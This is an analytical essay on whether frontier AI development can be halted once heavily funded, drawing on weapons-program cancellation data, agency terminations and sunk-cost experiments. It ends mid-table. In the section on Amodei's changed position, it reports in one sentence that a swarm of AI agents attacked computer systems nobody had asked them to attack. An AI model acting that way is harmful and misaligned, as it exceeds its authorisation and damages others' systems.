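# Can frontier AI development be halted once it is heavily funded?

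## What halting a program means, and the argument that AI cannot be halted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of that work, using very large sums of private money. Proposals to stop or slow this work go back at least to 2023. A common reply is that it is too late because too much money has already been invested. That reply can be checked against history, because governments and companies have tried to stop many other expensive programs, especially weapons programs, and have sometimes succeeded.

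People usually make the point in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Large spending on a program creates forces that keep the program going.
2. Those forces usually defeat attempts to stop it.
3. Frontier AI has these forces at least as strongly as earlier programs had them.
4. No available proposal could overcome them.

From these it is supposed to follow that nobody can halt frontier AI.

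Whether spending creates such forces is a causal question. Relevant evidence includes experiments on how people treat money they have already lost, and the votes of legislators whose districts hold the contractors' factories. Whether the forces usually prevent a halt can be determined by counting past programs, including those that ended early and left little trace. Omitting those would make stopping look rarer than it is. The comparison with AI depends on who has invested, who would lose work and which government agencies have a stake now. Premise 4 is a judgement about the future, which a count of past programs cannot settle.

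If "usually" meant that large programs survived nine out of ten attempts to end them, a halt of AI would be unlikely, other things being equal, but the tenth case would still show that large programs can be ended. The argument relies entirely on premise 4 to get from "unlikely" to "cannot".

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

The best-known recent version of this argument is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", and gives three reasons. First, the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. Second, if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and there is no way to make them stop. Third, there is so much money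 to be made, "literally trillions of dollars per year", that even the mildest restraints are politically hard to impose. Only the third reason is about money, so refuting it would not affect the other two.

Upadhyaya (2026) makes the claim more bluntly in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Upadhyaya argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI development, though governments can still steer it, and that trying to stop it would be undesirable anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. These are mainly reasons not to want a halt, so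 someone could accept them all and still think a halt possible.

By September 2026, Amodei had changed his position and was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither development reduced the money at stake. His view of what is worth attempting may have changed more than his view of what is likely to succeed, but the shift does suggest that judgements of what is "untenable" can change within a year.

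On the other side, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Karpf accepts much of the argument about money, including that every emerging technology bends toward it, but disputes that the incentives are fixed. Karpf argues that they depend partly on law, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, so a legislature that changes the rules also changes which uses are profitable. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, also treats AI development as a collective choice, and urges society to wait before building AI that matches the smartest humans across nearly every domain. Both works deny premise 4. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive wrote about pacing. That is a reason to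 check the chief executive's claims about feasibility against other evidence, though it does not make them false.

### Kinds of halt

A halt is any deliberate stop to a development effort, temporary or permanent. It comes in several kinds.

- **A cancellation** ends a program before it yields anything for use beyond testing. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in 1993.
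- **A truncation** ends a program early, after it has produced some usable units. The US Air Force once planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and ended up with 21.
- **A pause** is meant to end after a set time or when a stated condition is met. As Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported for the news site Axios, Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend).
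- **A permanent ban** rules out a whole kind of activity, including programs that nobody has started yet, and has no end date. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is one.

Confusing cancellation with truncation distorts the record. Counting the B-2 as a stopped program, for example, ignores the decades the Air Force has flown it. The distinction also affects what halting AI could now mean. Frontier AI already has paying users, so the field as a whole can no longer be cancelled in the strict sense, though particular unreleased models still can be. Stopping work on successors while keeping today's models in service would be closer to a truncation.

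Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. They favor a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophe, which they think might take decades. The moratorium counts as a pause because it has a stated condition for ending, although it could easily last longer than the governments that agreed to it.

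People have used the word loosely before, which muddled the debate. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, reports that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing that in a successful pause, participating governments would ban models above some size, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and would treat smaller models more leniently.

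Slowing development is also different from halting it. The September essay defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirming that it is, and states that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) surveyed company leaders for the Associated Press. Several backed a coordinated slowdown of this sort, while others objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The support from those leaders is some evidence that the industry would accept limits, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a halt.

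### What exactly would stop

A halt can also apply to very different amounts of activity.

| What halts | Who can order it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The company's managers | The company's other models and research |
| One project, such as a planned model or data center | The company, sometimes with partners | The company's other projects |
| A company's whole frontier effort | Its board, its owners or a government | Its rivals |
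| A country's industry | That country's government | Developers abroad |
| All development worldwide | Several governments together | Secret work, if verification fails |

Evidence about one row may not apply to the next. Anthropic's delay shows that a well-funded company can hold back a training run in the middle of a race, even when doing so loses ground to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the staff and computers had other work to do in the meantime, and the company kept selling its existing models. None of that would be true if it gave up frontier development altogether. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise covers only one company, and he could make it while still thinking a worldwide stop infeasible.

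The halt of the Super Collider was complete and lasting, but particle physics carried on. After Congress ended the project, European physicists went ahead with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which found the Higgs boson in 2012.

Each row of the table is harder than the one above in some ways, but the obstacles also change. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a forum post, describes how a developer that stops alone gives up profit for certain to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, and that another developer may cause anyway. If all its rivals have to stop too, it no longer loses customers to them, and its restraint is no longer futile. A worldwide halt adds the problem of verifying that every party is keeping the agreement. A single government might therefore be able to stop the companies on its own territory even if countries failed to reach a treaty,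 and a company that refuses to stop alone might still stop under a rule that bound everyone.

### How companies build frontier AI, and who pays

Frontier AI runs on specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Together, the chips and data centers provide compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Training one frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note.

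In training, software passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge and is the stage Anthropic postponed. Further stages shape its behavior and teach it to carry out tasks. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a customer sends a request.

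Spending keeps rising because models get predictably better at almost every mental skill researchers can measure when they are trained with more compute and on more tasks. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern. As long as it holds, a company has a fairly dependable way to turn money into a better product. Companies must first raise the money from venture investors, large technology firms, lenders and, since Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, ordinary shareholders. Customers then pay for inference, by subscription or by usage. That income, and the prospect of more, helps raise money for the next, larger round.

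Data centers, unlike a half-built submarine, have more than one use. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will also be able to run millions of copies of it. If a ban covered only training, data center owners could therefore keep selling the use of existing models. How much that income would reduce investors' losses depends on how heavily they were counting on models that do not exist yet.

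### Three meanings of "heavily funded"

Money already spent, money promised under contract and money people expect to earn can all make a program look unstoppable, but in different ways.

Suppose the owner of a data center has spent $6 billion on it. Finishing it would cost another $4 billion, and abandoning it would mean $3 billion in penalties to builders and suppliers. If the owner expects the finished building to bring in R billion dollars in revenue, finishing yields R − 4 and stopping yields −3, so finishing is better if R is greater than 1. If the penalties were only $0.5 billion, R would have to exceed 3.5. In general, with a remaining cost C and an exit cost X (the cost of stopping), the owner should finish if R > C − X.

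The sum leaves out the $6 billion because it is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover whether or not the project continues. If it keeps the project going, that is because people are reluctant to admit a loss or because the spending created jobs and allies. Contractual commitments are a better reason to continue, but they can be bought out, and they shrink as the contracts run out. Expected revenue is the best reason of the three but also the least certain, since it consists of beliefs about the future.

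Most of the public argument about AI concerns this last kind of money. Amodei's trillions of dollars a year are earnings still to come, and so is the $30 trillion market that, as Karpf notes, Anthropic was citing ahead of its share sale. These expectations have spread well beyond the AI companies' own backers. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) identified optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. Studies of the sunk cost fallacy are of limited use against an argument based on expected earnings, because an investor who expects trillions isn't throwing good money after bad. But a government that outlawed the next generation of models would cut R directly. The obstacle would then be political, since the government would have to pass the law over the objections of everyone who stood to lose.

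### Why weapons programs are the usual comparison

Weapons programs are expensive and slow, and governments keep detailed records of them. Fear of a rival often drives them, as it does AI development. People in the field also readily make the comparison. Upadhyaya writes that AI systems past a certain level of capability begin to resemble nuclear technology, and calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb, have been common for years. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the Cambridge scholars Martin and Halina warned around 2019 that such analogies take unearned authority from a famous success.

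Some of their objections are outdated, including the claim that no AI project was anywhere near the Manhattan Project's cost, which they put at about $30 billion in today's money. Their point about who pays still holds. A single wealthy state funded the bomb, whereas profit-seeking companies develop AI and respond to different incentives. A weapons program normally ends when the one government buying the weapon stops paying. A legislature can't end frontier AI development by cutting its own spending, because most of the money comes from investors and customers.

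This makes AI easier to halt in some ways and harder in others. Private backers can leave without a vote or a hearing as soon as they stop believing in the returns, while a failing weapons program may continue for years because its factories employ voters. A government can also forbid a private activity that it has never funded. But AI products have daily users, a source of support that an unfinished missile lacks. Martin and Halina suggested the electrical grid as a better comparison, since it began in private hands, grew piecemeal, and came under regulation before it could work at large scale. That precedent is somewhat encouraging for people who want to govern AI but gives little support to the idea of halting it.

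## How often large weapons programs are cancelled

By the end of fiscal year 2012, the US government had cancelled 53 (19%) of 278 major weapons programs that entered full development between 1970 and 2007. These figures come from *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process and Funding* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon.

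Full development begins when the Pentagon commits to designing a particular weapon for production, after earlier work on the technology. A program is legally "major" if it is expected to cost more than $300 million in research or $1.8 billion in purchases, at 1990 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

McNicol and colleagues counted a program as cancelled only if it produced nothing for use beyond testing. The one exception among the 53 is the C-27J cargo plane, which they included because its 21 aircraft went straight into long-term storage.

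The count excludes secret "Special Access" programs, programs that ended before full development, and programs that the Pentagon had never formally classed as major or that had shrunk below the threshold. Sixteen known cancelled programs fell outside the count for reasons other than secrecy. Adding them would raise the cancellation rate to 69 out of 294, or 23%, though this is a rough adjustment because it adds no surviving programs of the same kinds.

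The Pentagon, which had wanted the weapons, formally initiated more than three quarters of the cancellations. The Secretary of Defense's office initiated 43% and the military services 34%, while Congress initiated 15% and the White House 7%. These shares come mostly from the final official report on each program, which rarely mentions private pressure. For example, a service that expects Congress to end a program may end it first to keep control of the money.

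Half the cancellations came within 4.3 years of the start of full development, although one program lasted more than 18 years. Only eight of the cancelled programs had reached low-rate production, in which a factory makes a small first batch, and only the C-27J had reached full-rate production. Much of this pattern comes from how cancellation is defined, because ending a program early counts as a truncation once the military has put finished units into service. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that production protects a program.

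McNicol and colleagues therefore also checked how many units the military bought, or still planned to buy, in 71 programs that entered full development between 1989 and 2007. The number was at least 90% of the original plan in about three quarters of them, so production seems to protect most programs. But it was less than half in nine, or about one in eight, including the F-22 fighter (29%) and the Zumwalt destroyer (30%). Some of the smaller cuts had little to do with failure. For example, the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter was cut to 55% of its planned number, although it has a reputation as a model program.

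### Cost overruns

Most weapons programs with severe cost overruns survived among the 176 for which McNicol and colleagues could estimate cost growth. The government had cancelled 25 of the 176. Cost per unit had grown by at least 50% in 50 programs, and the government cancelled 10 of these (20%), compared with 15 of the other 126 (12%).

Most of the cancelled programs did not have severe overruns either. Of the 25 with estimates, 15 had cost growth below 50%, and five of those 15 were running below their original estimates. Average growth was 42% for cancelled programs and 32% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

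The analysis is weakest on the other 28 cancelled programs, because the official reports lacked the necessary data for them. The result depends heavily on how those programs' costs were changing.

| Assumption about the 28 programs | Cancelled, if costs grew by 50% or more | Cancelled, if costs grew by less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 126 (12%) |
| All had severe overruns | 38 of 78 (49%) | 15 of 126 (12%) |
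| None had severe overruns | 10 of 50 (20%) | 43 of 154 (28%) |

Programs with severe overruns were about four times as likely to be cancelled as other programs under the second assumption, but slightly less likely under the third. The data therefore don't show how much overruns matter, but at least half of the programs with severe overruns survived under every assumption.

Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a weapons program is in "critical" breach when its cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. The Pentagon must then either certify that the program is essential to national security, which lets it continue, or notify Congress that it is cancelling the program. The Congressional Research Service reports 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012, but does not say how many of those programs were cancelled.

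Sentinel, the Air Force's new intercontinental missile, has continued after a critical breach. Its estimated cost rose by nearly $35 billion to more than $129 billion, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Air Force is restructuring the program.

A 2025 executive order set a stricter test by making any major program more than 15% over cost or behind schedule a candidate for cancellation, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Order Targets Sentinel, Other Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. Past administrations kept many programs with larger overruns. But the order measures costs against a program's current baseline, which the Pentagon can revise, and it only requires officials to consider cancellation.

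### Budget cuts

The timing of cancellations follows the defense budget much more closely. Spending on new equipment fell by 57% after inflation between fiscal years 1985 and 1993, and the government cancelled 22 major programs from 1986 to 1993. It cancelled another 11 between 2009 and 2012, when this spending again fell sharply. Those two periods cover 12 of the 43 years studied but contain 33 of the 53 cancellations. That is nearly three a year, compared with about two every three years the rest of the time.

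By comparison, changes in the Pentagon's rules for supervising programs made little difference. McNicol and colleagues compared five successive sets of rules and found no consistent effect on the number of cancellations per year. The one possible exception was the 2000s, when the rate was higher and senior procurement officials were unusually active in ending programs.

The budget finding was weaker when McNicol and colleagues first divided the years simply into those with rising and falling funds, with a p-value of 0.063 (a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time). Equipment spending had also fallen steeply after the Vietnam War, with hardly any cancellations. They then regrouped the years to separate sharp cuts from everything else. This was sensible because the post-Vietnam cuts fell largely on munitions and on replacements for aircraft lost in combat. But they had already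 seen which years had few cancellations, so the stronger result from the regrouped data should be treated with some caution.

The first wave of cuts coincided with the end of the Cold War. The government cancelled the Small ICBM and a plan to carry Peacekeeper missiles on trains largely because the Soviet threat had faded. The fading threat also helped to shrink the budget, so the effects of the threat and the budget can't be fully separated using these figures.

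Even so, a shrinking budget makes cancellation more likely, since the Pentagon can no longer pay for everything it has started. *Watching the Defense Department's Waste Line*, by the journalist Mark Thompson for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, similarly attributes most cancellations to "a lack of cash" and few to poor performance. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a collapse in investment. This pattern suggests that AI would be harder to halt while investment is still growing, although 20 of the 53 cancellations occurred when funding was stable or rising.

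### What a one-in-five rate can show

The 19% cancellation rate doesn't measure how often attempts to stop large programs succeed, because nobody tried to stop most of the 81% that survived. The success rate could be well above 19%. The survivors include weapons that were cheap, popular and on time, along with a few that survived a serious attempt to cancel them, such as the V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft, which Dick Cheney tried and failed to end as defense secretary. To learn how often attempts succeed, a researcher would have to count them, including those that officials dropped before announcing them.

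The figure also describes an average program, while frontier AI looks more like a flagship program. McNicol and colleagues did not report cancellation rates by size. Some very large programs have been cancelled. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles, in 2009, and POGO puts the money lost at $20.7 billion. It puts the loss on the cancelled Comanche helicopter at $9.8 billion. The F-35 fighter, which POGO calls the most expensive weapon in history, has continued. These examples don't show whether a program's size makes cancellation less likely.

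In *The Political Economy of Large-Scale Defence Projects*, Dall'Agnol (2024) compares three flagship programs in depth: Future Combat Systems, the B-2 bomber and the F-35. He argues that success requires workable technology and broad agreement among the president's administration, Congress and the military, and that a foreign threat helps but isn't essential. Dall'Agnol chose the three cases because they turned out differently, so they can help explain why programs fail but can't show how often they do.

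The total also depends on how cancellation is defined. POGO cites the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which counted 28 programs that the Pentagon killed in the decade after September 11, 2001, having spent $75 billion on them. McNicol and colleagues found 21 cancellations from 2001 to 2012, a slightly longer period. POGO's own examples of killed programs include the Zumwalt destroyer, although the Navy bought three.

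Finally, a weapons program is a single project, and none of the 53 cancellations required the United States to give up a field of technology. The 19% rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how often a developer or government might abandon a particular AI model or data center after committing to it, but it is much less useful for judging whether a whole country could stop frontier development.

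### Cancellations since 2012

More recent evidence suggests that cancellations remain fairly common. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. During the review, program officials reported that three programs had ended or were about to end: the M10 Booker armored vehicle, the Constellation frigate, and OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites. The Navy had also dropped a hypersonic anti-ship missile.

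The Space Force terminated OCX in April 2026 even though the program had lasted more than 13 years and cost over $7 billion. The frigate is harder to classify because the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two and is still reviewing those two. If they enter service, the program will count as truncated rather than cancelled.

Three or four programs ended in about a year, a rate similar to that during the earlier budget cuts, but this time the Pentagon was planning to spend more. The estimated cost of the programs in GAO's assessment rose by over $50 billion in a year, to more than $2.4 trillion. GAO attributes the three terminations to long delays caused by development problems that the programs could not overcome. Poor performance can evidently end a program even without budget cuts, though a single year is too short to show a trend. GAO gives no long-run cancellation rate, and its assessment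 omits classified programs, so the 2015 study is still the better guide to cancellations over a longer period.

### Federal agencies and other programs

The belief that governments never stop anything owes much to a 1976 study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, or about 15%, had disappeared. But *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that this method misses every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

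Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis's article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so they ended at a rate of nearly 4% a year. Kaufman's figure works out to about 0.3% a year, less than a tenth of that.

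The 59% figure overstates how often the work itself stopped, because Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions changed, even if some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it set up a new board to do the remaining work. Most employees of the National Biological Service moved to another agency, but the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. Some agencies in the sample were temporary from the start. Lewis accepts that the government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it.

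*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that restructuring and termination were both common among federal programs. In a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put the chance that a program will change form or end at 4 to 5% a year during its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would change form or end within ten years. Patashnik adds that people think programs never end because they remember the survivors, such as Social Security, and forget the rest.

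Weapons programs seem most likely to be cancelled when they are young. This may be because programs become harder to cancel as they gain supporters, as the argument about AI assumes. It could also be because weak programs are cancelled early and the strong ones remain, in which case age itself gives no protection. Survival rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Lists of technologies that people held back

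Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology. Commenting online as MMMaas, he described a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation. The candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and an early Soviet version of the internet.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argues that abandoned technologies are more common than people think. Abandoned proposals are easier to overlook than weapons that were built, because they may survive only in a footnote or a secret file. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so miss that someone deliberately chose not to pursue it. These are good reasons to think that the familiar record understates restraint.

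The list can't show how common restraint is, because it includes only cases where restraint seemed to have occurred. Its 160 cases would be 80% of the total if people had seriously considered 200 technologies, but only 1% if they had considered 16,000. Leaving out technologies that went ahead also makes restraint harder to explain. Public hostility might feature in many of the 160 cases, but it would explain little if it were equally common among technologies that went ahead.

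Many entries on the list are also not deliberate halts. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years before 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who found gasoline cars more masculine, but the limits of batteries are at least as plausible a cause. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a similar list that includes many cases it has not investigated, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

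The list does show that people have sometimes held back from technologies that looked promising or even inevitable. Maas also warns on Verfassungsblog about applying this to AI. Some abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable product along the way, and a single institution often controlled them. AI has many developers, and its intermediate products already sell.

By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. That is a much higher cancellation rate than for the Pentagon's major weapons programs, but the count includes programs that governments only considered, without spending much money or building anything.

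## Sunk costs: when past spending keeps a project going

Most major weapons programs survive, and people often explain this by the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project to avoid writing off what has already been spent. But a project may also survive because finishing it is now the better choice, even if starting it was a bad one.

### When it makes sense to continue

Suppose a finished project would be worth V, and finishing it would cost a further R. (In the earlier data center example, R stood for revenue; here it is the remaining cost.) By stopping now, the owner could recover L from selling or reusing what already exists, but would have to pay an exit cost of X. The owner should continue if

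V − R > L − X

The left side is what the owner gets from now on by finishing, and the right side is what the owner gets by stopping. Past spending appears on neither side, as in the data center example.

Suppose a finished project would be worth $5 billion, completing it would cost another $4 billion, and its assets could be sold now for $2 billion. Finishing yields $1 billion. If stopping costs nothing, it yields $2 billion, so the owner should stop. If stopping costs $1.5 billion in penalties and clean-up, it yields only $0.5 billion, so the owner should finish. Finishing becomes the better choice once the cost of stopping exceeds $1 billion. A high resale value, which data centers may have, makes stopping more attractive.

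Ignoring sunk costs can favor finishing a project that nobody should have started. Suppose a project costs $10 billion in total and will be worth $5 billion. Starting it is a mistake, but the owner has already spent $6 billion, none of which can be salvaged, and there is no exit cost. Finishing costs another $4 billion and produces something worth $5 billion, so the owner loses $5 billion in total by finishing and $6 billion by stopping. Someone who continues a bad project is therefore not necessarily committing the sunk cost fallacy.

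Following the rule can still end badly if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the owner spends the last $4 billion, and the engineers then report that they need another $4 billion. Finishing still appears to yield a net $1 billion, so the owner pays again. If this happens once more, the owner will have spent $18 billion on something worth $5 billion, although every decision was correct on the figures available. The owner's mistake was trusting the engineers' forecasts after they had already been wrong, which can look just like the sunk cost fallacy to an outsider.

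### Experiments on past spending

To isolate the fallacy, researchers have to vary past spending while keeping future costs and benefits the same. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company whose $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar was 90% complete. A rival had just begun selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. A separate group considered whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane, with the rival's plane already on the market, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

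In a follow-up, students with the part-built plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who had not started. Past spending may therefore keep projects going partly by making people too optimistic about V, in which case they could apply the decision rule correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they sold season tickets for a university theater at $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and people in the two discount groups used about 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect over the whole season, so this is fairly weak evidence.

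One explanation is that each further loss hurts less than the one before. For example, if the pain of a loss equals the square root of the amount in millions of dollars, losing $1 million causes 1 unit of pain, $9 million causes 3, and $10 million causes about 3.16. Someone who has already lost $9 million risks only about 0.16 more units by betting another million, and could remove much of the pain if the bet succeeds.

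Arkes and Blumer add that people dislike looking wasteful. They asked students whether a printing company should buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. If the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, 49 of 64 said yes. If it had just spent the $200,000 on another press, only 43 of 81 did, although the bargain press offered the same proportional improvement in both cases. So besides prolonging a bad project, past spending can discourage a good new investment.

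### Responsibility for the original decision

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published a study of a different influence, whether people had made the original decision themselves. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) describes the design. Participants imagined a company with falling income that had to choose which of two product lines would get extra development money. Some made the choice, and others read that somebody else had made it. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either become profitable or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

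Staw found that people put far more money into a failing line of business if they had chosen it themselves. The company had already invested the same amount either way, so past spending alone can't explain the difference. People seem to have been defending their own judgement, which is closer to fear of blame than to a mistake about sunk costs.

Białek and colleagues repeated Staw's study with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than in the original, and found no such effect. Participants put more money into successful lines than failing ones, regardless of who had made the first choice. The replication left out one step, in which Staw had asked the people responsible to briefly justify that choice, which may have made them more committed to it. A later preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found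 partial support for Staw's result.

If responsibility does matter, it may change how people read the evidence. In experiments by Schultze (2012), participants who had started a course of action interpreted information about it in ways that favored reinvesting. That would make a project's original backers poor judges of whether to keep funding it, even if they were trying to be fair.

### How strong the effect is

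Psychologists call persisting with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment", whether the reason is past spending or something else. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the research on its many proposed causes. According to the Project Management Institute's *The psychology of project termination*, the three that had received the most attention were sunk costs, the wish to justify oneself, and nearness to completion.

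Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 results on sunk costs alone. In the 62 about whether to put more money into a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If willingness to continue follows a bell curve, the average person who has already spent a lot is keener to continue than about two thirds of people who have spent little or nothing. This is a moderate effect, and the two groups still overlap a great deal.

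The effect was smaller among people who weren't students, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect among experienced officials and executives. But familiarity with economics made no significant difference. The effect was stronger when more time passed between the first investment and the later one, which would matter for weapons programs that take a decade. Roth and colleagues also warn that many of the studies measured other influences along with sunk costs, especially the studies of decisions about continuing a project.

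The results are less consistent when people make actual choices. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and mostly ignored the cost of the trip when deciding whether to leave. They also describe a large field experiment in Zambia, where households that paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which people were more likely to continue after spending more in hypothetical stories, but less likely to in a task with actual choices. Bidders in penny auctions, who pay for their bids even if they lose, do show the fallacy. Sunk costs evidently affect some decisions, but not reliably enough to predict that any particular program will survive.

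### Money spent or work completed

In the radar plane question, students who had spent more money were also much closer to a finished plane, so either fact could have persuaded them to continue. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*.

Their first experiment, with 582 business students, involved a material to hide submarines from sonar. The students were more willing to approve the next $1 million if the project was closer to completion, but the amount already spent had no significant effect. The second experiment, with 226 students, reused the original plane story. The table gives the students' average estimate of how likely they were to approve the next $1 million.

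| Already spent | Project 10% complete | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

When a project was nearly finished, the likelihood of continuing it rose by about 19 percentage points, but having spent nine times as much made almost no difference. Telling students that they had made the original investment themselves also had no significant effect.

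Conlon and Garland suspect that people gradually replace the goal of making money with the goal of finishing, which would be no more rational than honoring sunk costs. But a project that is 90% complete usually needs less money to finish than one that is 10% complete, so students who preferred the nearly finished project may have been following the decision rule.

The finding also limits what sunk cost research can show about AI. Frontier AI has no agreed point of completion, because a company that finishes one model starts on the next. Being nearly done might keep a particular training run going, but not the whole effort. But if many people believed that human-level AI was very close, investors could be reluctant to stop, much as participants in these experiments were when the plane was almost finished.

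### Good reasons to consider past spending

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to take past spending into account, because past spending carries information, reputation matters, and people have limited money and time.

If a company knows there is oil under exactly one of ten plots, spending money on nine dry holes raises the chance that the next hole will succeed from 10% to 100%. But if the company had thought there was only a 50% chance of any oil, nine dry holes would leave a 9% chance of finding some in the tenth plot. Past spending can therefore be a reason to continue or to stop, depending on what it has revealed.

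In *Mnemonomics* (2011), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely explain attention to sunk costs as a response to limited memory. Someone who can't recall why a project looked promising may take the size of the original investment as a clue. Government departments keep files, but the people who understood them may have left.

A company that has spent most of its budget on one product may be unable to afford a better one, which would make finishing the first its best option. This reason to continue is weaker for a national government, which can usually move money to another program.

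Reputation is more complicated because the interests of officials and the public can differ. Contractors may demand better terms from a government that often abandons projects, which is a real exit cost to taxpayers, but an official's embarrassment is not. In the example with V at $5 billion, R at $4 billion and L at $2 billion, taxpayers do better if the project stops, provided there is no exit cost. An official who gives the embarrassment of stopping as much weight as a $1.5 billion exit cost will finish the project anyway. Leaders of the Manhattan Project likewise knew they would have to justify its cost.

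Such officials may be right to expect people to think less of them for stopping. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the course*, ran three experiments with 3,888 people in total. Observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who had persisted with a doubtful course of action than to those who had backed out. Those who persisted were also more trustworthy, returning 15% more money. Yet people were just as likely to persist in private as in public, so they weren't doing it only to impress observers. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already absorbed others' standards.

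### Telling the explanations apart

A project may continue after heavy spending for at least three reasons. Decision makers may reason badly, they may fear blame, or they may correctly judge that little remains to be spent. Each reason implies something different about how the project might end.

| Why the project continues | What could end it | What a new leader would probably do |
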